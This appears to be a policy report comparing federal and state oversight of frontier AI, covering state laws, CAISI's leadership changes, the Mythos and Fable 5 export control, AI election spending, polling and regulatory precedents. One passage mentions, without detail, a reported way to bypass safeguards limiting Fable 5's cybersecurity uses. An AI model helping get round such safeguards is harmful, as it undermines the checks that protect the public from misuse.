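States can reduce differences among their laws without Congress, most simply by copying a common text. For commercial contracts, nearly every state has adopted most of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that outside experts drafted. Bommasani and colleagues urged California to align its AI standards with those of other governments to spare developers unnecessary work, and SB 53 has since become an informal model law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's rewrite of the act brought even its penalties closer to California's.

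Under mutual recognition, a state would accept compliance with another state's law as compliance with its own. The frontier laws do this only for federal standards. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a developer relying on this provision in New York's law must send the state a copy of each federal incident report when it files the report. Illinois is stricter and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, will accept a federal standard only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

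The states could extend this approach to each other. California could accept an incident report filed in Illinois, and if New York ever required audits, it could accept one done under Illinois law. Developers could respond by choosing the most lenient state, so mutual recognition works best among states whose rules are already similar, as these three are.

An interstate compact, a binding agreement between states, could go further and create a joint office to receive incident reports and approve auditors. But a compact takes time to negotiate, and the Constitution requires Congress's consent if the compact would increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. An administration that opposes state AI laws might well argue that a compact on AI would do that.

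These arrangements are all voluntary. A fourth state could still pass a frontier AI law that conflicts with the other three states' laws, and only Congress or a court could stop it.

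## Which level of government is better able to oversee frontier AI?

The federal government could oversee frontier AI better than any state, because it has intelligence agencies, national laboratories and the power to act nationwide. But it has not used these advantages well so far. CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings. The states know less about frontier models but have been quicker to pass laws on them. Both levels of government are open to industry pressure.

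### Bullock's case for federal capacity

Bullock argues for building up federal oversight in five steps:

1. AI may seriously affect national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the government will probably have to regulate it much more heavily.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do that work. It has far more expertise and money than the states, and nobody could realistically trust a state with complex national security projects.
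4. A government can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months.
5. The federal government should therefore start building it as soon as possible.

Someone can accept all five steps and still want to keep the state laws. Bullock himself thinks the June draft would do more harm than good as written, because it displaces too many of them.

The third step is most convincing when oversight depends on secret information. Suppose a developer tells Illinois that someone has stolen a model's weights. The state can question the company, but the National Security Agency (NSA) may already know which foreign group has the weights, and it can't freely share that with a state emergency agency. Some tests also require secret information, because a tester has to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model gives useful help with one.

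### CAISI's record

CAISI's limited resources make the federal advantage look smaller. The office gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In 2025, CIO Dive noted concern about proposed budget cuts and the loss of key staff at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

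The administration has renamed the office twice, and by October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The first change, in 2025, moved the emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The leadership changes probably did more damage. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall before he had settled in, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned in July, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has led the office as acting director since then.

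In June, reports emerged that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House about these reports on June 26, which shows that some Republicans were worried too. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Closer ties to the president might bring CAISI more money and attention, but critics told the Associated Press that the White House could tone down findings the industry dislikes.

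This record weakens Bullock's claim about federal expertise in the short run, but it supports his advice to start building now. A law that fixed CAISI's duties and required it to publish would make the office harder to neglect. The federal government also has expertise outside CAISI. The NSA knows far more than CAISI about cyberattacks, though WilmerHale says staff and budget cuts have weakened the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

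### What the states have

The states have assigned frontier AI oversight to offices that mainly do other things. California's incident reports go to an agency that prepares for wildfires and earthquakes. New York's AI office is part of a department that supervises banks and insurers, and Illinois relies on its emergency management agency and attorney general. The California attorney general's department has several thousand employees and New York's financial regulator has more than a thousand, but few of them work on AI. It is not yet clear how many people New York and Illinois will assign to their frontier AI laws.

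Money may be less of a problem than expertise, at least in Illinois, because the state can charge large developers for its costs. If it spent $10 million a year, as much as CAISI gets, and split the bill equally among five developers, each would pay $2 million. It would be harder to persuade people who can test frontier models to work for a state emergency agency.

Bullock doubts that Illinois can run a complex auditing program for technology companies based elsewhere. He also questions whether New York's financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. But the state laws require fairly little of regulators. An attorney general's office can check whether a company follows its published framework, and its lawyers have long sued companies that mislead the public. The office would need many more specialists to decide whether a model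 is safe enough to release.

### The response to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, was an early test of federal readiness. Bullock writes that the administration had dismissed national security concerns about AI for months. It changed its stance because Mythos was good at finding software vulnerabilities, and officials considered requiring developers to get a license before releasing a model, much as the Food and Drug Administration requires approval for drugs.

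The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 was much milder. It asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review, and a developer that refuses breaks no law. The NSA leads the testing of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, a sensible choice for that task. The order also gives tasks to the Treasury secretary and the head of CISA.

### Fable 5 and the export control

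Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under export control law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A company that can't check every user's nationality may therefore have to block all users, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

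The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls of its kind. According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities. The company said the problem was narrow and that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

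The restriction lasted 18 days. On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards for security assessments.

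Supporters of federal control can point out that no state could have taken a model off the market nationwide in a day. A state attorney general would first have had to persuade a judge. Supporters of state laws can answer that the same episode shows how much federal oversight depends on whoever is in office.

Bullock thinks the episode shows why Congress should act. He argues that even if the decision was right, the government was caught by surprise and used powers designed for something else, without giving the company due process. Anthropic also wants a statute. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

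Which level is faster depends on the kind of action. The federal executive branch can stop a release within a day if it has the legal power. Congress is the slowest and has passed no frontier AI law. States enacted three such laws between September 2025 and July 2026, though only California's is in force.

### What companies, advocates and state officials want

Most large companies prefer federal rules, but they differ on what should happen until Congress passes them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. It has since backed the Illinois law and asked for more money for CAISI. Anthropic also prefers federal rules but has supported strong state laws in the meantime. Both companies already publish safety policies, so laws that require such policies add fairly little to their work and bind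 their less careful competitors.

In March 2025, Google also asked the White House for national rules on frontier models in place of differing state ones. Meta has put money into state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker, lists Meta committees for state races in Texas and Illinois, and two others that held $65 million but had spent nothing by June 2026. Investors at Andreessen Horowitz want light federal rules that override state laws, partly because the start-ups they fund would have to follow any state rules.

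Safety groups want strict federal rules but mostly oppose giving up state laws in exchange for weak federal ones. Most would probably accept the one-to-one preemption that Bullock favors. Child safety groups object that the draft might override state chatbot laws without giving children comparable protections. Labor unions want to keep state limits on software used to hire, monitor or replace workers. The AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, opposed the 2025 moratorium.

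State officials of both parties mostly want to keep their powers. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against the moratorium in May 2025, a month before the Republican governors sent theirs. Democratic governors have been more willing to regulate frontier developers. Newsom and Pritzker signed frontier laws, though Colorado's Jared Polis favored a federal pause on state laws. The attorneys general have another reason to resist preemption, because state laws let them investigate and sue.

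### Which level is easier to influence?

Federal preemption would let a company that wants weaker rules concentrate its lobbying on Congress and the White House instead of spreading it across many states. But a single state has less power than the federal government, and its governor may fear losing jobs and tax revenue if a large developer leaves. Industry was among the groups consulted when California's legislators weakened Senate Bill 53, and New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble the California bill.

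The White House has relied heavily on AI companies' cooperation. In September 2026 Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that six frontier developers joined the pact and that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards.

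Clayton is one of four leaders of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Another is Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. His background gives critics a reason to want an independent regulator, though it doesn't prove that the firm influences him. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to examine AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project.

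States can have conflicts of interest too. Fox Business reported that Newsom's office promoted a partnership with Anthropic that gave California's agencies and local governments a 50 percent discount on Claude. A state that gets a discount from a developer may be less eager to sue it.

### The money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the federal rules. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. That is nearly eight times CAISI's annual budget.

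Most of the money came from two rival networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman, at least $25 million | Anthropic, at least $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm |
| Primary for New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |
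| Candidates supported in primaries, by mid-2026 | 25 of 28 won, one lost, two awaited a vote | All won except Bores |

The primary results come from an article on the website of Representative Lieu's office. Groups favoring more safety rules outspent those favoring lighter regulation early on, by nearly $28 million to $22 million as of late June, according to Transformer's count, reported in Fortune (2026).

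Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that the money not pay for election work, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The condition may have had little practical effect, because the nonprofit also had $30 million from undisclosed donors. The nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to the network's committee for Democrats in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Staff at OpenAI and Google joined Anthropic's staff in giving to Public First, so not all employees followed their companies' leaders.

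Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was the most expensive target. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million, slightly less than the figures in the table. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026), so the nomination still went to a supporter of state regulation. Other state legislators may still have taken the campaign as a warning that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars in attacks.

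In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Most Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, but so did many other Republicans that night. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The networks' success in the primaries is therefore weak evidence that their money changed votes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

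### What voters want

Polls suggest that Americans want more regulation and slightly prefer that the federal government lead it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from February 17 to March 20, 2026. It found that 65 percent of respondents and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead, 52 percent chose the federal government. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points, so the true figure could be slightly below half.

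In a second survey of 1,320 adult citizens, conducted from June 16 to July 19, 68 percent said "too little", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The center called the figure unchanged, although the Fable 5 episode happened between the two surveys.

Other polls asked only about federal action. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 40 percent of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent thought it very urgent. A large survey of political battlegrounds found overwhelming support for a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

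In a University of Maryland survey, 74 percent of respondents favored requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions. A majority also found convincing the argument that this would be government overreach, so support might fall if opponents campaigned against the rule.

None of these questions was about whether Congress should block state laws. Someone who wants the federal government to lead may still want California to have stricter rules, so the 52 percent is weak evidence of support for preemption.

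Elections give voters only loose control over AI policy at either level. Voters judge a governor or attorney general on many other issues as well, and the head of CAISI is appointed. Voters can sometimes decide issues directly at the state or local level, and in November they rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But those votes were about construction and its local effects, so they are weak evidence of what people think about safety audits.

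### Do the states only fill a gap?

Many supporters of the state laws describe them as temporary. Newsom and Pritzker both said they acted because Congress had not. If that is the only reason for the laws, the states should give them up once Congress passes adequate rules.

The main reply is that Congress might never act without pressure from the states. Companies facing several state laws have a reason to ask for a federal one, and legislators who want preemption have to offer something in return. Obernolte's June 2026 deal with Trahan was such a trade.

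The reply is only partly right. Trahan said Mythos's abilities had moved her to support the bill, so a new danger played a part along with the state laws. Members of Congress also first responded to state regulation by trying to ban it. More than a year after California passed its frontier law, the pressure had produced several federal bills but no federal law.

State laws could matter more after Congress acts. AI is changing quickly, and Bullock fears that a bill like the June draft would lock in rules written for 2026 models. If preemption is permanent, companies that are content with the federal rules have little reason to let Congress strengthen them. If preemption expires after three years, those companies have to return to Congress or face new state laws, which gives legislators a chance to demand stricter rules.

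## What happened when other industries faced the same dispute?

The federal government and the states have had similar disputes over mortgages, car emissions, nuclear power, personal data and drug labels. Preemption had its worst results in mortgage lending, where a federal agency removed state protections and put little in their place. It has caused less trouble where a binding federal standard already existed and the states kept some power.

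### Mortgage lending

In 1994 Congress restricted the terms of very expensive home loans, but the law covered only about 1 percent of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit (Di Maggio and Kermani 2016, *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*). Congress then failed to act as predatory lending spread, and states and cities passed their own laws (Engel and McCoy 2012, *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection*). By January 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had laws stricter than the federal one. Many of these laws limited penalties for paying off a loan early or required lenders to check that borrowers could repay.

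In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage credit. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey the state laws, so researchers could compare the two groups.

Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, studied about 1.1 million subprime and other nonprime mortgages made from 2002 through 2006. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They measured how defaults on national banks' loans in states with strong lending laws changed after the exemption, relative to defaults on national banks' loans in states without such laws. To remove the effect of local market conditions, they divided this relative change by the same measure for independent mortgage companies.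 They also adjusted for credit scores, house prices and unemployment.

On fixed-rate refinance loans, the odds of default at national banks in strong-law states were 35 percent below the baseline before the exemption, but only 21 percent below it for loans made in 2005 and 2006. The independent companies' odds hardly changed. The study therefore attributes a 20 percent increase in the odds of default to preemption. The other kinds of loan gave very different results:

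| Type of loan | Estimated effect on odds of default, 2004 loans | 2005–2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate refinance | +20% | +20% |
| Adjustable-rate refinance | +1% | 0% |
| Fixed-rate purchase | +2% | −10% |
| Adjustable-rate purchase | −23% | −31% |

Ding and colleagues point out that state laws restricted refinancing more than home purchases. That would explain an effect near zero on purchase loans, but not a 31 percent drop in the largest group in the sample. The drop suggests that banks and independent companies were changing differently for reasons unrelated to preemption, which could have distorted the 20 percent figure too.

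The sample also leaves out loans that lenders kept instead of selling to investors, and loans that had already ended by December 2006. A later version of the study, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), found its most robust results for adjustable-rate refinance loans, where the 2010 version had found almost nothing. Both versions conclude that preemption made refinance loans riskier, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

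Other research supports that conclusion. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* reports that where national banks had a large share of the market, competing lenders responded to the exemption by offering riskier loans themselves. Ding and colleagues used some of those competitors as their benchmark, so they may have understated the harm.

Di Maggio and Kermani compared counties within the strong-law states and found that preemption raised annual lending by 11 percent. Where national banks were most common, it cut delinquencies by about 30 percent during the boom, probably because easier credit helped struggling households keep up their payments. An evaluation in 2006 might therefore have judged the policy a success, but in the bust preemption raised delinquencies in those places by a similar amount.

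Preemption was not the main cause of the mortgage crisis. *The Economic Impact of Eliminating Preemption of State Consumer Protection Laws* (Mason, Kulick and Singer, 2010), a paper supported by the American Bankers Association, cites an OCC estimate that national banks and their subsidiaries made only about 10 percent of subprime loans in 2006. The state laws also imposed costs on lenders. *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (Whalen, 2004), a study of bank stock prices, found signs that these costs were greatest for smaller lenders that operated in several states.

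Mason and colleagues quote the law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, who wrote in 2008 that the problem was "the failure of federal law to offer a suitable alternative", not preemption itself. The OCC had about 1,700 examiners, far more people than any state has working on frontier AI. But it relied largely on guidelines and bank examinations, while the state laws it displaced were binding.

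Congress curtailed this kind of preemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but the dispute continues. In May 2026 the OCC declared that federal law overrides escrow interest rules in New York and 13 other states and territories (Consumer Finance Monitor, *OCC finalizes rules confirming preemption of state mortgage interest on escrow laws*, 2026). These rules cover the interest paid on accounts that hold borrowers' money for taxes and insurance. American Banker's *OCC finalizes rule preempting state escrow interest* describes the decision as part of a broader Trump administration push for preemption.

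The 2004 exemption resembles the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws more than it does the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state duties with federal ones. Mistakes would be harder to detect in AI than in lending. Researchers could measure the effect on mortgages because thousands of borrowers default every year and some lenders still had to follow state law. But catastrophes are rare, and a federal AI law would cover every frontier developer, leaving no comparison group.

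### Car emissions

Congress first regulated car emissions in 1965 without saying whether states could do so too. Carmakers feared what an appeals court later called an "anarchic patchwork" of rules. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards but exempted California, which had begun controlling air pollution a decade before the federal government.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained how the exception works in a 2026 opinion, *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. California must first determine that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must then grant a waiver unless it finds that California's determination was arbitrary, that the state does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards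 are inconsistent with the federal program, which gives carmakers time to develop new technology.

Since 1977, other states have been free to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. A carmaker therefore faces at most two sets of standards. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's rules, and the states following them accounted for about 40 percent of new light vehicle registrations. The federal government has copied California too. In 1988 the state required cars to carry devices that diagnose emissions problems, and Congress did the same two years later.

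The EPA has granted California more than 100 Clean Air Act waivers and fully denied only one, but the system depends on federal cooperation. In February 2025 the EPA reclassified three waivers as "rules", which let Congress repeal them by a simple majority that June. One had allowed California to require that electric vehicles make up 35 percent of new car sales in 2026 and 100 percent in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). California and ten other states sued over the repeal, and Nelson Mullins' *Proceed With Caution* (2025) described the case as moving slowly.

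The EPA reclassified four more waivers in June 2026 and another two in July. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell ordered it to undo the June reclassification while California's lawsuit continues. The EPA said it was considering an appeal, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that California will indefinitely lose the power to regulate tailpipe emissions if the administration wins.

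Congress could copy this system for AI by setting federal duties, letting California seek permission to exceed them, and letting other states adopt California's version. Developers would then face at most two sets of rules. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) includes waivers in its proposal for shared federal and state authority. But California won its exception because it had severe smog and more experience regulating it than the federal government. California has experience with frontier AI too, but an AI catastrophe would not threaten it much more than other states.

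A waiver would also let the Commerce Department decide how strictly California could regulate AI. A federal floor would avoid that problem, because states could exceed it without federal permission. The main reason to limit the number of rulebooks is weaker for AI than for cars, since a car has to be built to a particular standard, while an AI developer can satisfy several disclosure laws with one document.

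### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for giving the federal government control over how AI is developed and the states control over how it is used. The federal government alone regulates radiation safety at nuclear plants. States decide whether they need a plant, where it may go and what it may charge for electricity.

In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. The utility PG&E sued, and in *PG&E v. State Energy Commission* (1983) the Supreme Court upheld the ban. The justices said a state could not ban plants out of concern for radiation safety. But they accepted California's argument that plants with nowhere to send their waste might become unreliable and expensive, and they declined to investigate the legislators' true motives. The country still has no permanent disposal site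 for that waste, and California has approved no new nuclear plant since.

A state that controls use can therefore undo much of the uniformity that federal control of development is supposed to bring. Under a similar split for AI, Ohio could not tell a developer how to train a model, but it might forbid hospitals from using the model because of its cost or reliability. The developer might then be unable to sell the model to hospitals in every state, even with a single national rule on development.

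Federal control of nuclear safety did not end lawsuits under state law either. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a jury could award punitive damages against a company whose plutonium had contaminated a worker, even though states could not regulate the plant's safety directly.

The comparison with AI has limits. A reactor stays in one place, so a state that refuses one has little effect on customers elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses every commercial reactor before it operates, while no federal agency licenses frontier models. Congress created the commission in the 1970s partly because its predecessor both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The FRONTIER Act would combine similar roles in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business.

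### Data privacy

Congress has never passed a general law on consumer privacy. In 2002, California enacted the first state law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and by 2018 every state had one. California also passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and about 20 states now have such laws. Many resemble Virginia's 2021 law, which is easier on businesses than California's.

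Congress came closest to passing a federal privacy law in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden much of California's privacy law. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, objected that it did not guarantee Californians the same protections, and the House never voted on it. A similar bill stalled in 2024 after a committee canceled a planned vote.

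Besides preemption, legislators disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue companies, and the 2024 bill lost the support of civil rights groups when its sponsors removed protections against discrimination. Even so, the history of these bills suggests that state AI laws may not push Congress into acting. Companies have faced a growing number of state privacy laws for two decades without getting a federal one. Each strong state law also gives that state's members of Congress a reason to oppose a weaker national rule.

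In health privacy, by contrast, Congress gave itself three years to pass detailed protections under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), and directed the federal health department to write them if it failed. Congress missed the deadline, and the department issued its rule in December 2000.

The HIPAA rule sets a minimum standard, overriding conflicting state laws unless they protect patients more strictly. A state can, for example, require extra consent before a clinic releases the result of an HIV test. Hospital chains and insurers have worked under both sets of rules for more than 20 years. They have to do the laborious work of comparing state and federal requirements one by one, but they can usually comply with both by following the stricter one. Frontier AI developers can usually do the same with state AI laws. HIPAA's main gap is that it applies to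 health care providers, insurers and their contractors, but not to many health apps.

Congress could set the same kind of deadline for AI. For example, if it did not agree on the details of safety frameworks within a year, the Commerce Department would write them. State laws would stay in force in the meantime.

### Drug labels

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) suggests that federal approval of AI developers' precautions often won't protect them from state lawsuits. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost part of her arm after a clinician injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not forbid the method. A jury awarded Levine damages, and the Supreme Court upheld the award by six votes to three.

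The Court reasoned that Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, so it could have obeyed both state and federal law. It added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers knew more about their products than the agency did.

The outcome changes when a company has less freedom or Congress has written a clear preemption clause. Generic drug makers must copy the brand-name label, so in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Court blocked similar lawsuits against them. A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on which version of a drug the pharmacist supplied. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked claims over a heart catheter because Congress had expressly barred states from adding requirements for medical devices that the FDA had reviewed in depth.

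Frontier developers are more like Wyeth than a generic drugmaker, because they can add safeguards without federal permission. An auditor's approval under the FRONTIER Act would probably not stop an ordinary injury lawsuit, especially since the bill preserves laws that apply to everyone. That could change if the government prescribed exact safeguards or Congress added a clause like the one for medical devices. But the FDA reviews clinical trials before a drug goes on sale, and AI auditors have no comparably reliable tests, so their approval is a weaker reason to protect a company from lawsuits.

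### What the better arrangements have in common

For cars and health records, the federal government set a binding standard before it displaced state rules or at the same time. The mortgage exemption removed state protections while the federal ones were weak. The FRONTIER Act would risk repeating that mistake until its main federal duties begin.

States could also respond when the federal rule was too weak. California could seek a waiver for its car standards, any state could pass stricter health privacy rules, and Levine could sue Wyeth under state law. These options limit the damage from a federal mistake and can help federal officials learn what works.

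A capable regulator also helps, but the OCC's record shows that a large staff is not enough without strong rules. CAISI has neither a large staff nor strong rules, so Congress would have to give its AI regulator money and authority before that regulator could reasonably replace the states.

These precedents are few and not a random sample, so they cannot prove a general rule. People cite the mortgage exemption partly because a disaster followed it. Preemption has worked better in some other industries. Mason and colleagues point to mobile phones, where customers paid more in states that regulated the service, until federal rules displaced state regulation in 1994. But state phone regulation mainly affected prices and competition, whereas the frontier laws address dangers to the public. The phone example is therefore a better argument against a state law that limits who can sell AI than against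 one that requires a safety plan.

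## Why should governments fund AI research when companies already spend so much?

Governments can fund useful AI research that companies neglect. Companies do too little research when most of the benefits would go to other people, and governments can fund some of that research. Large company budgets narrow the case for public funding, because governments gain little by funding work that companies would do anyway. Economists have found high returns to public research, but their main estimates cover science in general, medicine and defense rather than AI.

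### What companies and governments spend

Private investors put $285.9 billion into US AI companies in 2025, or 83 percent of the world total, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. Chinese companies received $12.4 billion and British ones $5.9 billion.

Those figures leave out what the largest technology companies spend on their own operations. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the first four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84 percent from a year earlier. This money buys data centers, chips and other equipment, and only some of it supports research.

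Federal agencies reported about $4.2 billion of AI research and development for fiscal year 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026). The five companies plan to spend more than that on capital investment every two days. Stanford HAI's federal figure for 2024 is higher, at $5.9 billion, because it counts AI-related grants and contracts, which can include purchases as well as research.

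| Spending | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research and development | $4.2 billion | Fiscal 2025 |
| Federal AI grants and contracts | $5.9 billion | 2024 |
| OpenAI's computing, about half of it for research and development | $16.3 billion | 2025 |
| Private investment in US AI companies | $285.9 billion | 2025 |
| Capital spending by five technology companies | Up to $828 billion | 2026 |

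International comparisons are rougher. China's government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and state goals, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies from 2000 through 2023. European governments committed about $3.7 billion to AI contracts from 2013 through 2024, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom. Neither figure is directly comparable with US research spending, because the Chinese one consists of investments that may earn a profit and the European one leaves out research grants.

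### Why companies leave useful research undone

The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) gave the standard explanation for why markets produce too little research. Nelson pointed out that basic research often pays off in an unexpected field, where the company that funded it may have no product to sell. Arrow added that knowledge costs far more to produce than to copy. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge an idea without seeing it and has less reason to pay for it afterward. Companies may also avoid projects that are too risky for them, even when society could easily bear the risk.

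Suppose a research project would cost a company $100 million and earn it $80 million, while everyone else would gain $150 million. The total benefit would be $230 million, which is $130 million more than the cost. But the company would lose $20 million, so it would not start the project. A subsidy of slightly more than $20 million would change its decision, or the government could pay a university to do the work.

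Now suppose the project would earn the company $120 million. The company would pay for it without help, so a grant would only raise its profits. Officials often cannot tell these two kinds of project apart, and mistakes are costly because taxes discourage some work and investment. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, giving $100 million to each of ten projects costs an extra $300 million. The program is worthwhile if four of the projects would not have happened without the grants, since their net benefits total $520 million, but it does more harm than good if only two depended on them, since the total is then $260 million.

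AI appears to produce large benefits that its developers do not capture. Stanford HAI cites a survey that asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The answers suggest that users get $172 billion a year of value beyond what they pay, far more than the industry's US revenue from these tools. An older study by the economist William Nordhaus found that innovators usually keep only about 3 percent of the benefits of major technologies. However, the survey's total depends heavily on a minority of users. Users valued the tools at $125 a month on average, but the median was only $11.40.

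Competition can push companies to invest too much, so large benefits to users do not prove that they invest too little. If two companies each spend $10 billion to win the same customers, much of the winner's profit comes at the loser's expense, and some of their research duplicates the other's. Nelson also thought that companies with many products had more reason to fund basic research, because they could use more of its unexpected results. Google is such a company, and its researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. The case for public funding is therefore weaker for research that helps a large company improve its own models than for research with no obvious commercial use.

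### How high are the returns to public research?

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) estimates the average return to all research and development by considering what society would lose if it stopped innovating for a year. If research costs 2.7 percent of national income and produces all of the economy's 1.8 percent annual growth, then for every $100 of income, $2.70 of research adds $1.80 a year forever. If people discount future income by 5 percent a year, that stream is worth $36 today, or about $13 per dollar of research.

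That simple calculation is generous because research does not cause all growth, and new ideas take time and further investment to pay off. Even after allowing for these problems, Jones and Summers found it hard to get the return below about $4 per dollar. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, gives their result as $5 in its *Fact of the Week* (2021). But the method combines public and private research, so it cannot show whether government funding does better or worse than the average, as Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*.

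Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, found that increases in nondefense research funding led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. Research budgets and productivity can rise together simply because the economy is doing well, so they used historical records to classify every significant postwar change in research appropriations at five federal agencies and examined what happened to innovation and productivity afterward.

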